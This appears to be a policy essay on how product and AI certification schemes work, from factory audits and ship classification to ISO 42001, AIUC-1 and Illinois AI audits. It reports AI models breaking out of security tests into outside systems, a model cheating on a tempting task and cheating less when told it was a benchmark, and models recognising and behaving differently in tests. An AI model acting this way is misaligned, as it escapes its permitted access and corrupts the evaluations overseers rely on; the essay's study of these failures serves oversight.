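Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

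These are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. A returning auditor may find less because the factory has fixed the faults found last time, and a supplier that volunteers to pay may have little to hide. The researchers tried to adjust for differences between factories, but they could not assign auditors at random as Duflo and colleagues did. The finding about who pays is more credible because it agrees with the Gujarat result. The findings about teams suggest cheaper repairs, since an audit company can change which auditors it sends to a factory without changing who pays.

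A factory fire in Karachi in September 2012 showed that a bad audit can miss deadly hazards. More than 250 workers died at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory. Weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian company better known for inspecting ships, had certified the factory for good working conditions. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped the workers.

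### Ranking the inspectors of ships

RINA is a classification society, a body that checks whether a ship's hull and machinery are sound. Shipowners choose and pay the society, and many governments let societies issue the legally required safety certificates. RINA had classed the *Erika*, a tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had passed the *Prestige*, which sank off north-west Spain in November 2002 and spilled about three times as much.

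France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction in 2012. That year, an American appeal court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping because Spain had not shown that the society had acted recklessly.

Shipping had an advantage over most schemes because port authorities were already checking the certifiers' work. They inspect foreign ships and can detain an unsafe one until the owner repairs it. The authorities of Europe and Canada pool their results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, and they record whether the certifying society was responsible for a fault that led to a detention. Every year they publish a table that grades the societies on three years of these detentions.

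The table deals sensibly with the problem that a large society will have more failures than a small one. It takes 2% of inspections as the norm and allows for luck. For a society with N inspections, the limits are

2% of N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))

With 1,000 inspections, the limits are about 12 and 28 detentions. A society at or below the lower limit performs better than the norm, one at or above the upper limit performs worse, and any count in between could be chance. With 100 inspections, the lower limit is negative, so even a perfect record cannot earn a small society the top grade. This is frustrating for a good newcomer, but 100 clean inspections are weak evidence of good performance.

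Since 2011 the grades have also affected how often ports inspect a ship. A ship needs a highly rated society, among other things, to count as low-risk. Ports normally inspect low-risk ships only every two to three years, but inspect high-risk ships every five or six months. Inspections take up owners' time, so an owner now has a reason to prefer a strict society, the reverse of the usual incentive to shop for a lenient certifier.

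The European Union also tightened its supervision of classification societies after the *Erika* sank. It set up a maritime safety agency that inspects them, and since 2009 it has been able to fine them as well as withdraw their recognition.

It is difficult to establish whether these repairs made the societies more accurate. Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution body. But the average was already below eight in the 1990s, before the *Erika* sank, and double hulls also contributed to the decline. The port data are also biased, because inspectors target ships they already consider risky. A society may therefore look careless only because it classes many old ships.

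### Power banks and China's compulsory mark

China requires the CCC mark on many consumer products, and since August 2024 nobody may make or sell a power bank there without it. A certifier tests a sample and inspects the factory before granting the mark, then returns for follow-up checks. In June 2025 Romoss and Anker, two of the best-known Chinese brands, recalled power banks that could overheat and catch fire. Romoss recalled about 490,000 and Anker more than 700,000. Certifiers suspended or revoked certificates for products from several brands.

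Airlines were already nervous about power banks, which investigators suspected of causing a fire that destroyed a South Korean airliner on the ground in January 2025. On 28 June, China's aviation regulator banned passengers on domestic flights from carrying recalled power banks or any without a clear CCC mark. Certificates behind the mark were being withdrawn that same month.

The rule was defensible, since an unmarked power bank was probably more dangerous than a marked one. But security staff can see only the printed mark, which stays on the case after a certifier revokes the certificate. The rule also gave people a reason to want the mark even if they didn't trust it, and gave dishonest sellers more reason to print it.

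On 30 July 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees the mark, summoned eight CCC certifiers, Beijing News (2026) reported. It accused them of weak follow-up checks, mishandled certificates and lax review before approval. They included the China Quality Certification Centre, a leading certifier in the scheme.

On 11 August it announced the results of its 2025 spot checks. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reports that inspectors sampled 2,483 batches of 39 kinds of product, including fans, toys, gas stoves and electric bicycles, and that certifiers then revoked 764 certificates. Certifiers must also refuse new applications for seriously defective products for six months. The report gives no failure rate, and one can't be calculated from these figures because a single bad batch may lead to several revocations. The checks covered only 41% of the certifiers.

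These tests are a form of market surveillance, and they caught products that the certifiers had evidently missed or tolerated in their own follow-up checks. As with the road tests that Europe introduced after Volkswagen's fraud, someone other than the original tester checked products under less favourable conditions. Without a failure rate for earlier years, nobody can tell whether CCC products have improved.

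On 18 September, CCTV News (2026) published six cases from the regulator, which give the best account of what a certifier did wrong. One was Shanghai Tianwei, which certified power banks. Its inspectors found factories that could no longer guarantee quality, but it kept their certificates valid. It also found products that differed seriously from the approved version but did not suspend their certificates promptly. In some cases it marked inspection findings as resolved although the factory's corrections did not meet the requirements. The authorities cancelled its right to certify power banks and lithium batteries, confiscated 77,600 yuan of income and fined it 200,000 yuan.

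Tianwei's inspectors had noticed the problems, but the company failed to respond properly. More frequent visits would not have helped, but a rule that automatically suspends a certificate after a serious finding might have.

The six cases also allow a rough check on whether the fines deter. If a certifier keeps its improper income G when nobody notices, and loses it and pays a fine F when somebody does, cheating pays on average as long as the chance of being caught is below

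G ÷ (G + F)

For Tianwei the threshold is 77,600 ÷ 277,600, or 28%. Another certifier, Beijing Haihang Shidai, skipped required site visits and forged files. It lost 4.18 million yuan of income but was fined only 311,000, so inspectors would have to catch 93% of such cheating for these penalties to deter it. No inspectorate catches that much. The authorities also withdrew Haihang's approval, which ended its certification business and was the real deterrent. The formula overstates the gain from cheating because it ignores the cost of doing the work, but it shows how little some of the fines add to deterrence.

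### What accuracy costs

In Gujarat the flat fee was 21,000 rupees (roughly $400 at the time) more per audit than control plants paid on average, and the back-checks cost extra. Much of the extra money paid for measurements that auditors under the old system should already have been making. The researchers raised the money for the pool. A permanent scheme would need a levy on the plants, so the audited firms would still pay, but their payment would no longer depend on the audit result.

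Testing products from shops costs less if the testers choose well which products to test. Energy Star tries to limit the burden on each manufacturer, and EPA lets a brand dispute a failed test before disqualification. The dispute process protects honest makers from laboratory mistakes but gives a bad product more time on sale. Publishing each certifier's record costs even less where public inspectors already collect the data, as they do in ports, but in most product markets nobody collects it.

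Stricter checks can also reduce the number of certifiers, as they did when Europe made every notified body for medical devices reapply, which left manufacturers in a queue. China's regulator can remove Shanghai Tianwei from the power-bank market fairly safely as long as other certifiers can take over its clients. Removing a certifier as large as the China Quality Certification Centre would be much harder, because its clients would need somewhere else to go. A scheme that depends on one or two large certifiers may therefore be unable to enforce strict rules against them. Random assignment of auditors, as used in Gujarat, also requires several competent auditors to choose from.

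## What do existing AI certificates and audits vouch for?

No AI product yet carries a safety mark that shoppers know as well as Energy Star. Several schemes certify or audit AI, or soon will, but they check different things: a company's procedures, the behaviour of one software agent, or a developer's compliance with its own safety policy. These are the main ones as of December 2026.

| Scheme | What somebody checks | Who checks | Who pays | How long it lasts | How it can end |
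|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE mark, most stand-alone high-risk AI (from December 2027) | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight | The supplier itself | The supplier | No fixed term, but a major change requires a new assessment | Authorities can order the system off the market |
| CE mark, AI that needs a notified body | The same requirements | A notified body | The supplier | Up to four or five years | The notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate |
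| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm's procedures for managing AI | A certifier | The firm | Three years | The certifier can suspend or withdraw it |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of a chosen AI agent | An auditor and the scheme owner | The agent's vendor | 12 months | It lapses without a test every three months |
| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks | An auditor hired by the developer | The developer | One year | There is no certificate to withdraw, but the state can seek fines |

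### The CE mark for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act will extend the CE mark to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need, as Danish Standards explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

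Even then, suppliers will do most of the checking themselves. The Act lists eight areas in which stand-alone AI can be high-risk. In seven of them, the supplier assesses its own system, much as manufacturers of simple products do under Module A. In the eighth, biometrics such as face recognition, a notified body must assess the system unless the supplier has applied EU-approved standards in full. Publishing those standards could therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems.

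Notified bodies are also scarce. In May 2026 many national authorities had not yet designated any for AI, according to AI CERTs, a training company. BSI, the British standards organisation, already advertises assessments of biometric systems. A shortage would matter most for AI in medical devices, whose manufacturers have had to wait for notified bodies.

The CE mark will not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for their developers, and the European Commission enforces those duties directly.

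### Certificates for a company's AI procedures

Leading AI developers already advertise that they are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. The certifier examines how a firm identifies and manages AI risks, but does not certify that its models are safe. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold the certificate, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, which calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". CEPA adds that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Anthropic (2025) described its own certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for finding and reducing risks. A customer who sees only the badge could easily assume that it certifies more than this framework.

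Companies could buy ISO 42001 certificates before there was a standard for the certifiers. ISO published 42001 in December 2023, but its standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, followed nineteen months later, according to Tesseract Academy. Accreditation bodies approved some certifiers in the meantime. The American body ANAB accredited the assessment firm Schellman in September 2024. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names Schellman as the certifier of Anthropic, which announced its certificate in January 2025. Nobody could yet have judged Schellman's work against a finished standard for certifying AI management, though that doesn't mean the audit was poor.

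According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO had published even the final draft of the standard. To issue accredited certificates, a certifier must let an accreditation body watch it carry out an audit. A buyer therefore needs to know who accredited the certifier, which a badge on a website rarely shows.

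### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, which the American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closer to testing the product. It covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. Zeltser counts more than 50 requirements in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, including protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, an approved auditor gathers evidence while AIUC tests the agent, then sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

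An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This frequent retesting is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 because vendors change their agents often.

The arrangement has conflicts of interest. AIUC wrote the requirements, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, the first approved auditor, AIUC's team also helps customers fix weaknesses before it tests their agents. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers.

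Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The smaller the share of those losses AIUC bears, the weaker that incentive is.

Since July 2026, companies certified under AIUC-1 have been able to display an "AI Agent Trustmark" in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). UL, the American testing organisation, has a rival certificate for AI products. According to AI CERTs, it lasts three years, with annual visits, and UL can suspend it without notice.

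### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law was signed in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

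The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the law on these frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer writes the framework, so the audit resembles TRUSTe's check that websites kept their own privacy promises. But an AI developer in Illinois cannot promise as little as a website could, because the law lists the topics the framework must cover, including risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

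Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, the auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and names everyone who worked on the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

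The fee rule removes the most direct incentive to go easy on a developer, but an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. Illinois requires none of the safeguards used in the Gujarat experiment, such as random assignment of auditors and back-checks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

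Other proposals would give certificate holders legal protection. The first version of SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some injury claims, much as Hasbro's membership of TRUSTe's children's scheme spared it a fine.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). President Trump has also set out a self-regulatory safety framework. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the White House's deal with the industry for leaving a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from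 stricter rules on who may do them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can justify very different degrees of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit for audits of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can use | What they can detect | What they could miss |
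|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safety policy | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy work, selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment |
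| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

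At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. A certifier working at AAL-2 might have questioned PIP's purchase records but could still have missed a fraud that staff concealed before every visit. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. The $600,000 cost is a minor obstacle for the biggest developers, since it is 0.12% of $500 million, the revenue at which the Illinois law starts to apply.

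Most existing checks fall short of even the lowest level, AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They usually tested a model once, before the company changed it, and seldom examined how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work.

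Current assessments can show that a particular version did or did not do something dangerous in a particular set of tests. They give much weaker evidence about the company as a whole, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which people can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound test:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unchecked.
- The company later changes the system's instructions, filters or tools, and the result no longer applies.
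- Every component passes on its own, but they become dangerous when combined.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or have an interest in the market for them, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, so they may be too optimistic about how quickly auditing can improve. Their account of auditing's current limits is more credible because it does not help to sell audits.

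The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, because they often depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a growing industry whose customers are the laboratories it assesses.

### When certified developers' models broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in security tests had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) attributes the companies' incidents to failures in human-built test environments. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the models with internet access.

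At the time, Anthropic held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it had announced in January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) was still online on 1 December 2026.

OpenAI very probably held one too. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page carried an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge in June 2026 and still did in October. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not include the standard in its table of business products, and OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not 42001. The simplest explanation for these omissions is that both pages concern data security and privacy. Neither page names the certifier that OpenAI used for 42001.

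OpenAI also had a SOC 2 report on its security controls. The latest report covers the year to 30 June 2026, but the agent got out in July. The next report could include the incident, but only if the auditor treats test environments as part of the business products the report covers.

As far as public records show, no certifier suspended or withdrew either company's certificate, or announced a review. This is only weak evidence that the certifiers did nothing, since they may have demanded corrections privately or be waiting for their next regular visit. Suspension may not have been the right response anyway. A management-system certificate does not promise that nothing will go wrong, and a company can keep it if it investigates a failure and corrects the cause. The certificates may also exclude experimental work. OpenAI says its certificate covers its consumer and business "products and models",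 but it is unclear whether that includes models under test.

The public record shows that customers could not learn about the incidents from the badge. A customer who checked OpenAI's page in October saw the same badge as in June. Neither certifier published an account of whether the failures had changed its opinion, but METR published a short independent investigation of the OpenAI incident on 26 August, according to The State of AI.

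Public officials reacted more visibly. By 10 August, 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, and a senator had asked both companies about their security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In December the European Commission was assessing both companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

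Illinois's audits might have helped, since the framework must cover models that get around controls inside the company. The law's duty to report critical safety incidents probably would not have applied. The earlier version of the bill defines such an incident as one involving death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Breaking into a few companies' systems does not clearly qualify.

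### Can anybody certify AI yet?

The strongest reason to doubt AI certificates and audits is that the measurements behind them are poor. Brundage and colleagues note that some benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, are badly made or have leaked into the data used to train the models. Even a benchmark without these flaws may not measure the ability people care about. When testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, the results depend on their skill, so if they find no problem, the model may be safe or the testers may not have been good enough.

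A list of forbidden actions also leaves gaps. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI agent that sent a made-up tip to a police website while practising tasks on randomly chosen pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. An auditor who checked only whether the agent obeyed its written restrictions might have passed it. The EU has postponed its rules until standards are ready, which gives some official support to the view that certification is premature.

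Others expect certificates to improve through use. Zeltser, who has followed security certificates since before SOC 2, argues that each new one takes several cycles to prove its worth, as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers ask better questions. The State of AI makes a similar argument from other industries, where buyers' refusal to take the seller's word created the demand that paid for standards and assessors. On this view, waiting for perfect measurements would remove the pressure to develop them. Brundage and colleagues also want limited audits now, with research to make deeper ones possible.

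Certification marks do not reliably improve just by being used. The tests for American motorcycle helmets have barely changed since 1973, and TRUSTe sold its seal for years while skipping many of its annual reviews. Energy Star's light bulbs seem to have improved, and the difference is that testing found failures and EPA responded by checking other bulbs from the same factories.

AIUC-1 has a reasonable chance of improving in this way, because a company soon notices when its agent issues the wrong refunds. Customers are much less likely to notice a weak safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened. For those risks, certifiers will have to learn mostly from near misses, such as the incidents Anthropic found by searching its own records.

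## How could an AI safety mark be designed to survive a bad failure?

Certifiers can learn a lot from near misses, but a scheme also needs a plan for when a certified AI model does serious harm. Experience with implants, cars and websites only partly applies, because an AI scheme would cover very few products, those products change after testing, and some can distinguish a test from real use.

### Five models are too few for a track record

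Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so suppose a certifier has approved five models. The invented figures are the same as in the first calculation. A careful certifier passes 1 dangerous product in 1,000, a careless one passes 1 in 50, and the buyer starts out 90% sure that this certifier is careful. Then the buyer learns that at least one of the five models was dangerous.

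chance of this with a careful certifier = 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

chance of this with a careless certifier = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

confidence that the certifier is careful = (0.005 × 0.9) ÷ (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.096 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

The same news about a certifier with 1,000 products left the buyer 85% confident. When a certifier has certified only five models, one failure lowers the buyer's confidence nearly as much as a bad result from a single random test.

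After the failure, a clean record restores confidence in the certifier only slowly. Each further safe model raises the odds that the certifier is careful by about 2%, so returning to a 90% probability would take about 154 models without another failure, or about 31 years at five models a year.

Evidence about how the certifier worked can restore trust much faster. Suppose a careful certifier completes all the checks it promised 99% of the time, and a careless one 30% of the time. If an investigation finds that the certifier completed them all, confidence that it is careful rises from 32% to 61%. If the investigation finds that it did not, confidence falls below 1%. A scheme with few products therefore depends heavily on credible investigations.

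Having few clients also weakens the certifier's independence. If five developers pay equal fees, a certifier that offends one of them risks a fifth of its income. A single failure could also be one of the catastrophes that the Illinois audits are meant to prevent. Even the careful certifier's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a model capable of that.

### The certified model may soon be out of date

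Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and a changelog entry two days later covered revised safeguards. Its report on the next versions followed on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 was out by early November. These releases were less than three months apart, and even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes between a few weeks and a few months. A developer could easily replace a model before an auditor publishes a report on it.

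The model's name may not identify what the auditor tested, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system sent about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another testing firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things.

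### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but an AI model may learn in training to recognise when it is being tested, without anybody intending it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Today's models may well do better, since the newest in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer current.

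A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that they were treating a situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little information on how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

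In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt it to do so. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, a certifier could record about a fifth of the true rate of cheating.

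Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model often mentioned that it might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. That would mean ordinary tests make models look better behaved than they are. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect differed in size and direction from model to model. As Li and colleagues point out, a model might even behave worse in a test because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. A certifier therefore cannot apply a standard correction to its results.

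### A narrow claim with a date on it

The first design choice is what the mark should promise. A certificate could read, "On 1 March, testers spent 400 hours trying without success to get version 4.1, with the safeguards listed here, to tamper with medical equipment." The figures are invented, but a statement like this can be checked, and anyone can see when it no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

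Developers already publish dated claims and later revise them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in its security tests. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not include a comparable risk estimate.

However, few people read the small print, as the browser padlock showed. California's lawmakers evidently expected people to make a similar mistake. The state's new law on AI auditors, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the responsible agency to state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. A scheme owner would do better to put the date and version on the mark itself.

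### Retests and surprise tests

If a certificate covers a fixed version of a product, the product needs retesting when that version changes. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests leave a gap, because a developer can change its model the day after one. Brundage and colleagues propose reviews after new releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between for parts that change quickly. Retesting everything after each small update would create a queue like the one for European medical devices, so the scheme owner must define which changes require a retest. Developers shouldn't decide this themselves, because they have an obvious reason to call every change minor. An auditor could spot-check the changes classed as minor.

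Surprise inspections would have helped against PIP, and varied road tests do help against cheating carmakers. But an AI model may recognize a test even when its company doesn't expect one. Li and colleagues found that three leading models gave an average score above 0.83 out of 1 for "this is a test" on a group of standard benchmarks.

Certifiers can make tests look more like real work. In one method, from OpenAI researchers, the tester removes the last answer from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that some clues remain, because the style of the model that wrote the rest of the conversation still influences whether it is judged to be a test, even after the tester has replaced nine messages. They recommend using conversations from models in the same family as the one under test. A new model has no real conversations before release, so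 some of the most realistic checks may have to wait until people are using it. An auditor with access to the model's internal workings could also suppress its awareness of being tested and see what changes. A certificate ought to report how easily the model recognised the tests, as Li and colleagues recommend for all safety evaluations.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool, although it introduced those changes together with back-checks and bonuses, so their effects can't be separated. Its auditors measured smoke and waste water, which takes less judgement than looking for dangerous behaviour in an AI model, where two competent teams could honestly disagree. Back-checks would still catch auditors who did not do the work.

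Finding enough auditors should be a bigger obstacle than money. At $1 million or more for each AAL-2 audit, a pool for five developers would need at least $5 million a year, which a levy could raise from companies with hundreds of millions in revenue. But random assignment requires more than one firm that can do the job. Each firm would also need access to the secrets of several competing developers, who may resist that more than the levy.

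American lawmakers have not gone this far. The Illinois and California laws both let the company under assessment pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. They also suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. These two measures would be easier to introduce than a pool, but nobody has tested how much they help.

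### A register, and a way to remove a certifier

A public register should list every certificate, including suspended and withdrawn ones, and name the certifier, so that outsiders can study the scheme as Edelman studied TRUSTe. The port authorities' grading of ship classification societies is a poor model for grading AI certifiers, because it needs a large number of audits. For five audits, their formula gives an upper limit of about 1.1 failures, so a certifier could have one disaster without dropping below the norm.

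Besides the certifier's failures, an AI register would therefore have to record which promised reviews it carried out, how often back-checks contradicted its findings, and how many applicants it refused. This would have exposed TRUSTe's missing annual reviews without an FTC investigation. California's law requires each designated auditor to report yearly to the state on its methods and funding, but does not require any of these figures.

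The scheme owner also needs the power to dismiss a certifier without abolishing the mark, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. California's agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, and must consider factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American company auditors.

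An early version of the Californian bill also let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. That rule is simple and gives certifiers a strong reason to be strict. But in the five-model example, about a third of the certifiers dismissed after one failure would be careful ones. The final law drops this ground for revocation and focuses on the certifier's conduct, which seems wiser when competent certifiers are scarce.

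A scheme owner can credibly threaten to dismiss a certifier only if another certifier can take over. The owner should therefore keep copies of the test files so that the replacement does not have to start again.

### Suspend first, then explain

After a serious incident, the scheme should automatically suspend the certificate for the model involved until an investigation ends, to avoid delays like Shanghai Tianwei's. If the mark is a digital badge that the scheme owner hosts, the owner can change it on every website at once to show the suspension, which is impossible with a printed mark.

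Somebody other than the original certifier should investigate and publish the findings by a fixed date. Precise details should help buyers work out whom to blame, as the car-seat and dairy studies suggested. METR's report on the OpenAI incident in August 2026 shows that an outside group can produce a short account within weeks.

A company whose mark is automatically suspended whenever it reports a near miss will soon search its records less carefully. Anthropic found its three incidents through such a search. When a developer reports its own near miss, a deadline for retesting is probably better than suspension. Suspension should be immediate for actual harm or for a near miss that the developer hid.

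### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

California debated this question for a year and a half over SB 813, the bill that became its law on AI auditors. At each stage of the bill, a certificate had less effect in an injury case.

| Version of the bill | What certification would do for a defendant |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took due care, until evidence showed otherwise |
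| Law approved in September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

Supporters of the first version had a reasonable case. The scheme was voluntary, and protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to join. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent bodies could update safety standards faster than government agencies. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, wanted high standards without "endless red tape".

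*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that the bill gave near-total immunity from lawsuits. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Certifiers competing for clients would also have an incentive to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

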